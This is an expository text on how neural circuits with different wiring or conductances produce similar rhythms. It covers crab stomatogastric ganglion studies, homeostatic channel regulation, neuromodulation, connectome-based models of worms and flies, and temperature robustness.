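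The animals discussed so far had the same wiring with different strengths, but species can also differ in the wiring itself. The sea slugs *Melibe leonina* and *Dendronotus iris* both swim by bending their bodies from side to side. Sakurai and Katz (2017) showed, partly by using artificial synapses to rewire the circuits, that differently wired circuits produce this movement in the two species.

The *Melibe* circuit has eight identified interneurons, according to *Error Function Optimization to Compare Neural Activity and Train Blended Rhythmic Networks*. They form left-right pairs whose members inhibit each other. During normal swimming, the cells burst about every five seconds, with the two sides half a cycle apart. Unlike the pyloric pacemaker, the swim interneurons of these slugs do not burst on their own. *Pairing cellular and synaptic dynamics into building blocks of rhythmic neural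 circuits* models two ways a pair of such cells can produce a rhythm together. Either the cells inhibit each other, or one excites its partner and the partner inhibits it in return.

*Melibe* and *Dendronotus* are related and both swim by bending from side to side, but they use different circuits to do it. A biologist who knew only the *Melibe* circuit would have had good reason to expect the same one in *Dendronotus*. However, the two species' movements may still differ in detail, so the comparison shows only that a type of behaviour does not determine the wiring. It does not show that different circuits produced identical outputs.

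### Rats that solve one task in different ways

Stomach rhythms and swimming are simple and repetitive, but Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, looked for similar variation in a task that requires judgement. They trained rats to listen to a 1.3-second series of clicks. Each click came from the left or right and had a high or low pitch. In some blocks of trials, the rat had to turn towards the side with more clicks and ignore pitch. In others, it had to ignore the side and turn right if there were more high clicks and left if there were more low ones. The same sounds could therefore require opposite responses. Most rats took two to five months to learn to do this well.

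To describe how a brain might do this, Pagan and colleagues treated the activity of many neurons as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. As evidence builds up, the point moves along a line, with "go left" towards one end and "go right" towards the other. Each click pushes the point by a vector **i**. The network's own activity then brings the point back to the line, usually at a new position. A second vector, **s**, describes how the network turns a push into a lasting movement along the line. The lasting effect of one click is the dot product **s** · **i**.

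To solve the task, this product must be larger when a feature matters than when it does not. The difference between the two contexts is the sum of three terms:

$$\Delta(\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{i}) = \bar{\mathbf{s}}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{i}_{\parallel} + \bar{\mathbf{s}}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{i}_{\perp} + \Delta\mathbf{s}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{i}}$$

Here Δ means the change between contexts and a bar means the average over them. In the first term, the input changes along the decision line, so a relevant click has a larger effect immediately. In the second, the input changes at right angles to the line, and the network only gradually converts this into a difference along the line. In the third, the input stays the same but the network processes it differently, and the effect also takes time to appear.

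With single numbers in place of vectors, suppose that **s** stays at 1 while the input rises from 0.2 to 1 when a feature becomes relevant. The effect of a click then rises by 0.8, the same as if the input stayed at 1 and **s** rose from 0.2 to 1. A brain that changes the input could do so in the areas that process sound, while a brain that changes **s** would have to do so in the area that forms the decision. Any mixture also works, provided that the three terms add up to a large enough change.

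The team recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats and measured how quickly the effects of relevant and irrelevant clicks diverged. The difference appeared almost immediately in some cases and grew slowly in others. Even the same rat could handle location in one way and pitch in another.

These differences also showed up in behaviour. If the brain needs time to separate relevant clicks from irrelevant ones, a click just before the decision should have nearly the same influence in both contexts, whereas if the separation is immediate, its influence should already differ fully between them. Pagan and colleagues estimated the neural measure from clicks in the first half of each train and the behavioural measure from clicks in the second half, so that shared clicks could not produce a false correlation. The two measures correlated as predicted (r = −0.73; the sign is negative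 because one measure runs forward from the click and the other backward from the decision).

A rat's overall score therefore did not reveal its method, but a detailed analysis of many thousands of choices revealed part of it. The experiment could separate fast solutions from slow ones, but it could not show whether a slow solution came from a change in the input or in the network. The usual analysis of such recordings, which averages activity over many similar trials, was even less informative. When the team built artificial neural networks that used different mixtures of the three terms, the averaged activity looked much the same in all of them.

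### A calcium target that sets the channels

Neurons replace their ion channels throughout life, even as the animal grows. *Animal-to-animal variability in motor pattern production in adults and during growth* (2005) compared 12 juvenile lobsters with 99 adults and found very similar voltage patterns and phases, although the neurons had grown considerably. For the output to stay this steady, something must keep adjusting the conductances.

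The pyloric circuit also recovers from disruption. When experimenters cut off its input from higher centres, the rhythm can stop, but it returns over several days, sometimes after stopping and restarting several times. Isolated pyloric neurons at first fall silent and fire steadily when stimulated, but after three days in culture, the same stimulation makes them burst. Recovered circuits often have different conductances from the ones they started with (Stolting and Beer, 2026, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*), so the cells are evidently not returning to stored values.

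The leading explanation is that each neuron monitors its own activity through calcium. Calcium enters when the cell is active, so its average level indicates how active the cell has been. The neuron compares this level with a target and makes more or fewer channels until the two agree. Biologists call this homeostatic regulation. In a simplified form, the rule for each type of channel is

$$\frac{dg_i}{dt} = k_i\,(C^{*} - C)$$

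where $g_i$ is the maximal conductance of channel type *i*, *C* is the average calcium level, $C^{*}$ is the target, and $k_i$ sets how fast the cell adjusts that type of channel.

When a neuron has been too quiet, its calcium is below the target, so the bracketed term is positive and the neuron adds channels of every type with a positive *k*. If the new channels make the cell more active, calcium rises and the bracketed term shrinks. The changes slow and then stop when calcium reaches the target. If the cell becomes too active, the term turns negative and the number of these channels falls.

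This works only if making channels in these proportions raises calcium overall. Potassium channels usually make a cell less active, but the rule can still increase them as long as the other channels outweigh their effect. Otherwise, the rule drives the cell further from its target.

A great many combinations of conductances can meet the target, because the target is a single number and the cell has many conductances. The combination a neuron reaches depends on where it started and on its other properties, so neurons in two crabs can follow the same rule and end up with different conductances.

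The rule also explains why the settings correlate. Every channel type responds to the same calcium error, so for any two types the bracket cancels and only the ratio of their rates remains:

$$\frac{dg_1}{dg_2} = \frac{k_1}{k_2}$$

A neuron that starts with almost none of channels A and B, and adds three units of A for every unit of B, might reach its calcium target with 30 units of A and 10 of B. A second neuron following the same rule has more leak channels, so it needs more current to become equally active and stops at 60 units of A and 20 of B. Each conductance differs twofold between the cells, but both cells lie on the same line when A is plotted against B. A third neuron with 30 units of A and 20 of B might fire just as well, but a cell following this rule from a low starting point would never reach that combination. If one of the two rates were negative, one channel would decrease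 as the other increased, and the correlation would be negative.

O'Leary, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *How conductance distributions are shaped by activity-dependent regulation rules*, showed that correlations follow from simple control mechanisms of this kind. They add that the correlations do not appear when modellers search for every combination of conductances that gives the right behaviour. That fits the search for model LP neurons, which found no strong correlations. The solution set contains every combination that works, but living neurons occupy only the part that their regulation can reach. In this respect, Nowotny and colleagues were right in 2007 that a database of working models is not a sample of animals, even if the animals vary widely.

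The evidence from real neurons largely agrees with the theory. The review *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function* describes an experiment in which investigators removed the synaptic and modulatory inputs to stomatogastric neurons and then artificially imposed patterns of activity. The imposed activity restored most of the correlations between channel mRNAs, as predicted. In the neurons that drive the crab heart, *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons* found 14 correlated pairs of channels. Eleven combined a channel that carries current into the cell with one that carries current out, which could help keep the voltage in a working range.

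Models predict both positive and negative correlations between conductances, but studies of mRNA have reported only positive ones. Negative correlations do appear in measurements of the conductances themselves, so cells may make some of the adjustment after transcription. Activity may not be the only signal cells use to adjust their conductances. *Ionic current correlations are ubiquitous across phyla* mentions an unpublished observation that correlations between currents disappear within about two hours when neuromodulators are absent.

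### Keeping the bursts in order

Each neuron in this scheme responds only to its own activity, but the pyloric rhythm depends on the order in which different neurons fire. If LP and PY swapped places in the cycle, each could keep the same average activity, and neither would detect the change. Yet circuits that recover from a disruption return to the correct firing order.

Stolting and Beer studied how this can happen in a simplified model of the circuit, with three neurons that have no ion channels. Each neuron has an output between 0 and 1 and counts as bursting when that output exceeds 0.5. An evolutionary algorithm produced 100 different circuits with the correct burst order and realistic timing. The circuits were again degenerate, since 7 of their 15 parameters each covered more than 94 per cent of the allowed range.

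The modellers then gave the LP and PD cells of each circuit a homeostatic rule, which slowly made a cell more excitable if its output was below a target range and less excitable if it was above. They disturbed the excitability of both cells, switched on the rule and checked whether the rhythm came back. They also searched for the best targets for each circuit. For 71 of the 100 circuits, they found a rule that restored the rhythm after every disturbance that they tried. For another 26, the best rule worked after only some disturbances, and for the remaining three it never worked.

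Adjusting neurons to target levels of activity reliably produces the right burst order only if those levels never occur with a wrong order or without bursts. Suppose a rule adjusts the excitability of LP and PD until their average outputs reach 0.26 and 0.38. If every combination of excitabilities with those averages produces the pyloric rhythm, the circuit will always end up in that rhythm, even though the rule does not use burst order. If some combination gives the same averages with the wrong order, or with no bursts at all, the circuit can settle there instead.

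A systematic check of each circuit's possible averages found suitable targets for 80 of the 100 circuits. In 14 circuits, every pair of averages that occurred with a correct rhythm also occurred with a faulty one, so no choice of target could guarantee recovery. In one circuit, making LP more excitable lowered its average activity throughout the region where the rhythm was correct, so the rule pushed the circuit away from that rhythm.

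Regulating the PY cell as well mostly helped, although it gives the circuit more ways to go wrong. A third average often separated correct rhythms from faulty ones that matched on the other two, and only one of the 100 circuits still lacked a fully reliable rule. Some circuits never settled under these rules, and their excitability kept drifting around a closed loop. This was harmless when every setting on the loop produced the right rhythm.

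The tests were easier in one respect than what a crab faces, because the modellers disturbed only properties that the rule could adjust. If a synapse were damaged instead, it might be impossible to restore the rhythm by adjusting the cells' excitability.

Crabs presumably do not inherit a separate rule for each possible circuit, so Stolting and Beer also asked whether one rule could serve several. They compared pairs of circuits from the 80 that two regulated cells could maintain. For 97 per cent of the pairs, a single set of targets worked for both circuits, despite their different parameters. The figure was 69 per cent in a second collection of circuits, which had to burst in the right order but not match the timing of real lobsters.

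## One wiring diagram, many behaviours

Circuits with different settings can produce the same rhythm, and one circuit can produce several rhythms without any change in how its neurons are connected. In the database of model circuits, those with identical synapses produced five kinds of output when their cells differed. A neuromodulator can cause a comparable change in a living STG within minutes by acting on its existing cells.

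A biologist could therefore know a circuit's connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, and still not know what the circuit will do. How much this matters depends on what else the biologist knows about the cells and how precisely they need to predict the circuit's behaviour.

### From a peptide to a different rhythm

The STG receives some neuromodulators from the higher centres and others as hormones in the crab's blood, according to *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*. Many neurons in the higher centres fire spontaneously, so some modulators are usually present while those centres stay attached.

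One of the best-studied modulators is proctolin, a peptide (a short chain of amino acids). It binds to a receptor on the surface of an STG neuron. The receptor is not an ion channel, but it starts a series of chemical reactions inside the cell, and these switch on a current that biologists call $I_{MI}$. Other excitatory peptides have their own receptors, but *Neuromodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Neuronal Output* explains that their reactions lead to the same current. The peptide in effect adds one term to the membrane equation:

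$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = I_e - \sum_i I_i - \sum_s I_s - I_{MI}$$

Like the sodium current, $I_{MI}$ is negative, so it raises the voltage and brings the cell closer to firing.

Modulators can change the kind of activity as well as the amount, so a neuron that fired steadily may begin to burst. They also act on synapses, and a synapse that anatomists can see may have no measurable effect until a modulator strengthens it. Every neuron and synapse in the STG can be modulated in some way. Modulation changes when the neurons reach threshold, which may speed up or slow down the rhythm, shift its phases, or start a silent circuit.

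A peptide's effect depends on more than its dose. *Frequency-Dependent Action of Neuromodulation* reports that part of the current that proctolin switches on in the LP neuron soon fades. The size of the current therefore depends on how quickly the cell's voltage rises, which depends on the pace of the rhythm. In a model, this made proctolin's effect depend on what the circuit was already doing.

It also matters which neuron releases the peptide. Three kinds of neuron supply proctolin to the crab's STG, and *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission* describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated each kind and compared the results with adding proctolin to the dish. Each treatment affected the pyloric rhythm, but only one of the three kinds of neuron produced a rhythm comparable to that produced by added proctolin. Neurons often release other transmitters along with a peptide,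 which may explain the difference. If so, even a complete list of the peptides in the ganglion would not be enough to predict its rhythm.

### Neurons that change circuits

Diagrams of the STG usually divide its motor neurons into a pyloric circuit and a gastric circuit. Around 1990, researchers tested this division in the Jonah crab by identifying each motor neuron from the muscles it drives and recording when it fired. Many neurons fired in time with both rhythms. Some "pyloric" neurons could also fire with the much slower gastric rhythm, and every gastric motor neuron except the dorsal gastric could fire with the pyloric rhythm.

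The muscle anatomy fits this result. The inferior cardiac neuron, which most diagrams place in the pyloric circuit, drives muscles in the pylorus, the gastric mill and the cardiac sac at the front of the stomach. The investigators concluded that the crab has one connected pool of neurons that can form different circuits under different conditions.

A neuron that fires in time with a rhythm may only be following it, so these recordings do not show that each neuron helps generate both rhythms. A lobster experiment provides a clearer case of reconfiguration. Meyrand, Simmers and Moulins (1991), in *Construction of a pattern-generating circuit with neurons*, described how a modulatory input takes neurons out of several separate circuits and combines them into a new one that produces a swallowing-like movement of the foregut. The new circuit works differently from the original ones. Meyrand (1994),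 in *Dynamic Construction of a Neural-Network from Multiple Pattern Generators*, traced this effect to the rhythmic firing of two modulatory neurons, the PS cells.

The connections in the lobster's ganglion are the same before and after the PS cells fire. Labels such as "pyloric circuit" therefore describe groups of neurons that work together under certain conditions, and an anatomist could not identify these groups from the connections alone.

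### Several ways to make the same switch

A neuron's switch between rhythms can itself be degenerate. In *Competing oscillator 5-cell circuit and Parameterscape plotting*, Gutierrez, O'Leary and Marder (2013) explored a five-cell model inspired by the crab's ganglion. One pair of neurons inhibit each other and alternate quickly, and a second pair do the same slowly. Inhibitory and electrical synapses link both pairs to a fifth cell, the hub, which also oscillates on its own.

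In one version of the model, the hub fires with the slow pair. It switches to the fast rhythm if the inhibitory synapses onto it weaken, if the electrical synapses weaken, or if the inhibition within the two pairs weakens, even though this last change leaves the hub's own connections untouched. An experimenter who recorded only the hub's change of rhythm could not tell which synapses had weakened. The model is much simpler than the ganglion, but it shows why even a modulator's effect on a single cell may be hard to trace to its cause.

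A circuit can also produce more than one rhythm without any change in its parameters. Bem, Meyrand and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Stability and Pattern-Selection in Oscillatory Networks with Fast Inhibition and Electrical Synapses*, simulated networks of two, four and six cells. With fixed connections and conductances, a network could settle into a pattern where the cells fired together or one where they alternated. A brief signal at the right point in the cycle switched it from one stable pattern to the other. To predict such a network's activity, one would need to know its current state as well as all its parameters.

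### Reliable switching in unequal circuits

Neuromodulation is harder to explain when every animal has its own conductances, because the same dose of a neuromodulator might move one circuit into a new rhythm and silence another. Arthur Fyon and colleagues, in *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, simulated a circuit that controls the legs of a four-legged animal and switches between a gallop and a trot despite such differences. In their gallop, the two front legs move together and the two hind legs follow half a cycle later. In the trot, diagonally opposite legs move together.

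Each leg has one motor neuron. A second layer, with one pair of neurons for the gallop and another for the trot, inhibits the motor neurons. During a gallop, the gallop pair bursts in alternation and imposes its pattern on the legs, while the trot pair fires steadily. To switch to a trot, a controller makes the trot pair burst and the gallop pair fire steadily, without changing the connections or maximal synaptic conductances.

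The controller has to make a neuron burst even though its conductances differ from those of other neurons. It first condenses all of a cell's conductances into three numbers, which describe how the cell's currents respond to a change in voltage on fast, slow and very slow timescales:

$$\begin{bmatrix} g_{\text{fast}} \\ g_{\text{slow}} \\ g_{\text{very slow}} \end{bmatrix} = S\,\bar g$$

Here $\bar g$ lists the maximal conductances, and the matrix *S* gives the effect of each one at the cell's threshold voltage. The three numbers predict whether the cell will burst, fire steadily or stay silent. Many lists of conductances give the same three numbers, so cells with different conductances can behave alike. The controller adjusts a few of the conductances until the numbers reach their targets.

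Suppose, for simplicity, that a cell bursts when one of these numbers is 10. A cell that starts at 4 needs an increase of 6, while a cell that starts at 8 needs only 2. Adding 6 to both would take the second cell to 14, where it might behave differently. The controller avoids this by measuring each cell's current state.

With this method, all 200 simulated networks switched from gallop to trot, even though their conductances varied up to fivefold. That range is close to the two- to sixfold differences reported in crabs, although Fyon and colleagues describe it as far beyond biological limits.

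A simpler design, with one second-layer neuron for each gait instead of a pair, produced no regular gait from any of 20 starting conditions. Fyon and colleagues offer a proof that this design cannot gallop, but the proof has a gap. It divides the circuit's possible states into those where the front legs' neurons are ahead and those where the hind legs' neurons are ahead, separated by a boundary where the two are equal. This works if a single number describes each neuron, but a realistic neuron has a voltage and several gates, so the circuit can pass from one side to the other without the front and hind values ever all matching at once. The failed simulations are therefore better evidence against the design than the proof is.

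It is also unclear whether animals have anything like this controller, which has direct access to every cell's conductances. Calcium-based regulation also uses feedback, but it seems too slow to change an animal's gait.

Real circuits may gain some reliability by combining modulators. If two peptides activate the same current through receptors whose numbers vary independently, the variations partly cancel. For example, if each peptide contributes 1 unit of current on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between animals, the total averages 2 units with a standard deviation of about 0.42, so the relative variation falls from 30 to 21 per cent. In crabs, *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* reports smaller differences between animals when experimenters combined modulators at intermediate concentrations. Combining them at near-saturating doses gave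 no extra benefit in the LP neuron, probably because proctolin alone had already opened nearly all the available channels.

### What a map of connections leaves out

In a 2013 commentary that The Transmitter's article *Connectomics 2.0* calls seminal, Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder asked what neuroscientists would need besides connectomes to understand how circuits work. They drew on evidence from the STG and from the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons and has had a nearly complete connectome since 1986.

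The worm's connectome helped biologists find the neurons behind many behaviours, but it was a poor guide to which connections mattered. Early guesses about how signals flow, based on the wiring diagram, were largely wrong. When something touches the worm's tail, a sensory neuron called PLM makes the animal move forward. PLM forms 31 synapses with 11 classes of neurons, but only one class is essential to the response, and only four of the synapses lead to it. In the corresponding circuit for head touch, the essential link consists of 2 synapses out of 58.

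Some of the worm's wiring supports opposite behaviours. A sensory neuron called ADL detects a chemical that other worms release. Its chemical synapses drive the worm away from the source, while its electrical synapses promote gathering with other worms. The worm's internal state affects which behaviour prevails.

Bargmann and Marder gave two reasons why biologists cannot work out such outcomes from the connections. A cell's response to input depends on the conductances of its channels, which an electron microscope image does not show. Modulators also spread beyond the synapses where neurons release them, so the image does not show which cells they will reach. Larger animals' circuits can change in this way too. In the vertebrate retina, certain cells release dopamine around dawn, which closes electrical synapses and shifts the circuit from night vision to day vision.

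Later work has shown how much signalling the worm's connectome omits. Kramer and Flavell, in *Building and Integrating Brain-Wide Maps of Nervous System Function in Invertebrates*, describe a search that covered more than 55,000 possible pairings of peptides and receptors and found 461 new matches. The resulting map of peptide signalling has over ten times as many connections as the map of synapses. In another experiment, researchers activated neurons one at a time while recording from the rest of the worm's brain, and found many cases where one neuron affected another without a synapse between them.

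The fly connectomes also omit electrical synapses. In the pyloric circuit, for example, the voltage of the AB neuron dips when LP fires, even though LP has no direct synapse onto AB. LP inhibits the PD neurons, and their electrical synapses pass the effect on to AB. A map of chemical synapses alone would not show that route.

Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* quotes a phrase that many neuroscientists use to sum up their view: "A connectome is necessary, but not sufficient." Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, went further in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *CNS 2016 Debate*. He argued that knowing a circuit's form is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding brain function, although form does constrain function.

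The evidence from the STG and the worm strongly supports the claim that a connectome is not sufficient. Whether one is necessary depends on the goal. Benjamin Cowley, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, built a model of part of the fly's visual system before the full connectome existed, using recordings and the behaviour of flies with silenced neurons. The connectome later confirmed some of the model's predictions. A biologist who wants to predict responses may therefore manage without a wiring diagram. But Marder and Eisen's recordings fitted nine different diagrams, so a biologist who wants to know how the cells produce those responses needs to establish the connections somehow.

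### Networks that share every connection

If a connectome is not sufficient, the next step is to find out how much more information would be. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this with pairs of artificial networks. One network, the teacher, stands for a real brain circuit. The other, the student, has exactly the same connections but does not know the properties of the teacher's individual neurons. A typical network of this kind follows an equation such as

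$$\tau\,\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\,\phi(g_j x_j + b_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is the activity of neuron *i*, and τ sets how quickly it changes. $J_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, and the function φ converts a neuron's activity into output. The connectome supplies *J*, but the gain $g_j$, which sets how strongly neuron *j* responds, and the bias $b_j$, which shifts its threshold, remain unknown.

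These unknowns can change how even a single self-exciting neuron behaves, with no change in its connectome. Suppose the connection has a strength of 1, the bias is zero, and output rises in proportion to activity until it levels off. If the gain is 0.5, the neuron sends back only half of its activity, so the activity dies away. If the gain is 2, it sends back twice its activity, so the activity grows until the output levels off.

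In the talk *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran concluded that in larger networks, too, a connectome is often not enough to constrain the dynamics, even when the network performs a known task.

Recordings from a few neurons largely solved the problem. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar adjusted the student's gains, biases and similar properties until it reproduced the activity of a small sample of the teacher's neurons. The student could then predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance. They tested this on several teachers, including two with connections taken from flies: a circuit that controls movement in the larva and one that tracks head direction in the adult. Students without the connectome failed to predict the unrecorded neurons when given the same kind of recordings.

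Part of the reason is the number of unknowns. A network of 1,000 neurons can have a million connection strengths but only 2,000 gains and biases. The number of neurons that need recording depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce the activity. If 1,000 neurons all follow mixtures of the same three patterns, a few well-chosen recordings can reveal how those patterns change over time. Experimenters can also use the theory to choose which neurons to record first.

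This is encouraging for connectomics, but the student used the same type of equation as the teacher and was missing only the values of certain parameters. Brain modellers don't have that advantage. Their models may also leave out electrical synapses or peptides, and recordings from a few neurons might not make up for that.

### A fly's visual system from its wiring

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a model of the fly's motion-detecting pathways from the connectome and trained it on the task those pathways are thought to perform. They used no neural recordings to build or train it. Their success is the best evidence so far that connections can reveal a great deal about function.

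The model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Fitting each possible connection separately would have meant estimating well over a million parameters. Lappalainen and colleagues reduced this to 734 through several assumptions. The fly's eye consists of repeated units, so they gave each of 721 columns the same wiring. They sorted the neurons into 64 types and assumed that all neurons of one type share the same resting voltage and response speed. They also set the strength of each connection by a simple rule:

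$$w_{ij} = \sigma_{ab}\,\alpha_{ab}\,N_{ij}$$

Here $N_{ij}$ is the number of synapses between two neurons of types *a* and *b*. The sign $\sigma_{ab}$ indicates whether the connection excites or inhibits, and came from data on transmitters and receptors. The only free parameter was $\alpha_{ab}$, the strength of one synapse between those two types. Ten synapses between a given pair of types are therefore twice as strong as five.

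The training task was to estimate the direction and speed of movement in film clips. A second network, the decoder, produced the estimate from the model's activity. The decoder received only one instant of activity at a time, so it had to rely on the simulated neurons to detect motion.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models and compared the ten best with results from 26 experimental studies. Some visual neurons respond mainly when light gets brighter, and others when it gets darker. The typical prediction across these models was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference was known, and the best model was correct for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect motion, with T4 responding to moving bright edges and T5 to moving dark ones.

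The modellers then removed information to find out what the predictions depended on. Models with the full connectome but random values for the free parameters still predicted which cells prefer light or dark, but they were poor at predicting which cells detect motion, so training on the task was essential for motion. Trained models given only the connections between cell types, without the wiring of individual neurons, predicted activity poorly. The signs of the connections were enough to predict light and dark preferences. The wiring between individual neurons was enough to identify motion detectors, but predicting which direction each one prefers also required synapse counts. Merging the cell types into excitatory, inhibitory and mixed groups made the predictions about as poor as those of the models with random values.

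Even with all this information, the 50 models had different mechanisms. A T4c cell in a real fly responds to upward motion. In one group of models it also responded to upward motion, in another it responded to downward motion, and in a third it had no preferred direction. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the error was only about 0.4 per cent higher in the models with the direction reversed than in those with the correct direction. The decoder can presumably learn to use either arrangement, because it trains together with the model.

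The cause of the reversal was further back in the circuit, where two of the cell types that inhibit T4, Mi4 and Mi9, had swapped their preferences for light and dark. A researcher could discard the wrong models by measuring the direction that T4c prefers, and the remaining models would also have the right preferences for Mi4 and Mi9. This agrees with Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result that a few recordings can determine much of what the connections alone do not.

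Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that their method works best when each neuron connects to few others, because fewer connections allow fewer mechanisms. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. When 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, a second network given the same connections but not their strengths predicted the activity of individual neurons with a typical correlation of 0.85. At 80 per cent, the correlation fell to 0.38. Adding even rough estimates of the strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 in both cases.

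The method requires knowing the circuit's task in advance. Motion detection in flies is unusually well understood, but for many circuits a modeller would have to guess the task. The model also has no electrical synapses or neuromodulation, so it could not reproduce the kind of switching that occurs in the STG.

Connectome models have made correct predictions elsewhere in the fly. One simulation of the taste system identified neurons that help extend the fly's mouthparts towards sugar, and silencing those neurons in living flies blocked the movement. A broader study, *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* (Currier and Clandinin, 2025), compared predictions from connectomes with the visual responses of 91 cell types and found mixed results. The predictions were accurate for a cell's preferred orientation of a shape, but surprisingly poor for the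 size of the area that it responds to. The recordings did not support modellers' frequent assumption that a physically larger neuron responds to a larger part of the scene. Cell types with similar connections did not necessarily respond alike either. A few strong inputs had a disproportionate influence on each cell, which suggests that modellers could improve their predictions by giving those connections more weight.

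## How heat, chemicals and injury expose hidden differences

One extra recording would have distinguished the fly models that preferred opposite directions of motion. Such a recording is often hard to make in a living ganglion, because an experimenter usually has to block most of a cell's currents to measure one. Experimenters can instead change the conditions and see whether circuits that looked alike still do.

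In crabs, physiologists have mostly used heat to expose hidden differences. Heat affects every channel and synapse at once, and its effects are usually reversible. Crabs also encounter it in the wild, where a Jonah crab in shallow water can experience temperatures from 8 to 24°C in one summer day.

### Steady timing from 7 to 23°C

Biologists describe how strongly a process depends on temperature by its $Q_{10}$, the factor by which its rate rises when the temperature rises by 10°C. If the rate is $R_0$ at temperature $T_0$, then at temperature *T* it is

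$$R(T) = R_0\,Q_{10}^{(T-T_0)/10}$$

A $Q_{10}$ of 1 means temperature has no effect, and a $Q_{10}$ of 2 means the rate doubles with every 10 °C rise. Many biological processes have a $Q_{10}$ near 2, but those of ion channels range from 1.5 to almost 100.

These differences could easily upset a circuit. Suppose that two opposing currents balance at 11°C, and that the first has a $Q_{10}$ of 2 and the second a $Q_{10}$ of 3. At 21°C the second current is 1.5 times as large as the first, and at 31°C it is 2.25 times as large.

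Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010), in *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, warmed seven isolated crab nervous systems from 7 to 23°C. The pyloric rhythm sped up from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second, but each neuron still fired at the same point in the cycle. The team then measured several processes that influence when the LP neuron fires, including the h-current, which inhibition switches on and which helps LP rebound.

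| Measurement | $Q_{10}$ | Implied change from 7 to 23°C |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the rhythm | 2.32 | 3.8-fold |
| Phase at which LP starts | 1.00 | none |
| Inhibitory current in LP | 2.29 | 3.8-fold |
| A-current, maximal conductance | 1.90 | 2.8-fold |
| A-current, inactivation rate | 3.78 | 8.4-fold |
| h-current, maximal conductance | 3.13 | 6.2-fold |
| h-current, activation rate | 3.36 | 7.0-fold |

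The A-current delays LP's burst after inhibition, and the h-current makes it start sooner. Warming makes both currents larger and faster, so their opposing effects can stay roughly in proportion as the cycle shortens. Tang and colleagues tested this on the roughly 1,300 model LP neurons from the earlier search. LP's phase stayed steadier when the two currents had their measured $Q_{10}$ values than when temperature affected none of the currents.

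Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response*, later confirmed in real ganglia that the h-current helps keep LP's phase constant as temperature changes. When they blocked the current with caesium and warmed the preparations from 11 to 21°C, LP's burst moved earlier in the cycle. This complicated the explanation, because the h-current hastens LP's burst and blocking it should, if anything, have made the burst later. But caesium reaches every cell in the ganglion, and the PD burst also ended earlier in the cycle, which may have released LP from inhibition sooner.

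Tang and colleagues simulated 1,270 pacemaker neurons that all burst at 23.5°C but had different maximal conductances, and gave every channel gate a $Q_{10}$ of 2. Only 60.5 per cent burst at all the temperatures tested, down to 7°C, and sped up steadily with warming. About two-thirds of those also kept a roughly constant duty cycle. Among the other 39.5 per cent, one neuron fired continuously at 7°C and 15°C but burst at 11°C and 19°C.

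Requiring a circuit to work across a range of temperatures therefore rules out many settings that work at a single temperature. The requirement is realistic, since the review *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* reports that in intact crabs, too, the rhythm speeds up and keeps its phases as the temperature rises.

### Crashes above 23°C

In *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012) kept crabs in tanks at 7, 11 or 19°C for at least three weeks, then removed each nervous system and warmed it in steps of 4°C, up to 31°C. The three groups produced nearly the same rhythm between 7 and 23°C. Above 23°C, many of the nervous systems "crashed", or lost their regular rhythm.

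In one preparation, the rhythm was normal at 19°C. At 23°C some spikes were missing, at 27°C the LP neuron fell silent for long stretches while PD and PY kept firing, and at 31°C all three stopped. In some other preparations, PD and LP went quiet while PY fired continuously, and in others the rhythm came and went in irregular bouts. A few kept a robust rhythm even at 31°C.

Every preparation in the study recovered when it cooled, so heat damage does not explain these failures. The team also heated individual preparations to failure more than once. In the example they show, the second failure closely resembled the first, so the way a circuit fails seems to be a stable feature of that circuit.

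The rhythm at 31°C also depended on the temperature at which the crabs had been kept. It was less regular in preparations from the coldest tank than in those from the two warmer ones. Living in warmer water had evidently changed the circuits in a way that was barely detectable in recordings between 7 and 23°C.

Tang and colleagues argued that if all crabs had similar circuit parameters, their circuits should all crash in much the same way. The circuits crashed in different ways, which supports the view that crabs produce the same rhythm with different parameters. The statistical evidence is weaker than the individual recordings suggest. At high temperatures, the timing between neurons became significantly more variable across animals for two of the three pairs of neurons in the cold and warm groups, but for none in the middle group. The argument also does not establish how large the hidden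 differences are.

### Two ways for a pacemaker to stop

Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, studied the AB/PD pacemaker alone, using the drug picrotoxin to block its input from the rest of the pyloric circuit. They heated 14 preparations from 11 to 31°C. Up to about 19°C, the pacemakers ran at similar speeds. At higher temperatures they diverged: three kept speeding up until 31°C, four levelled off or slowed down, and seven crashed.

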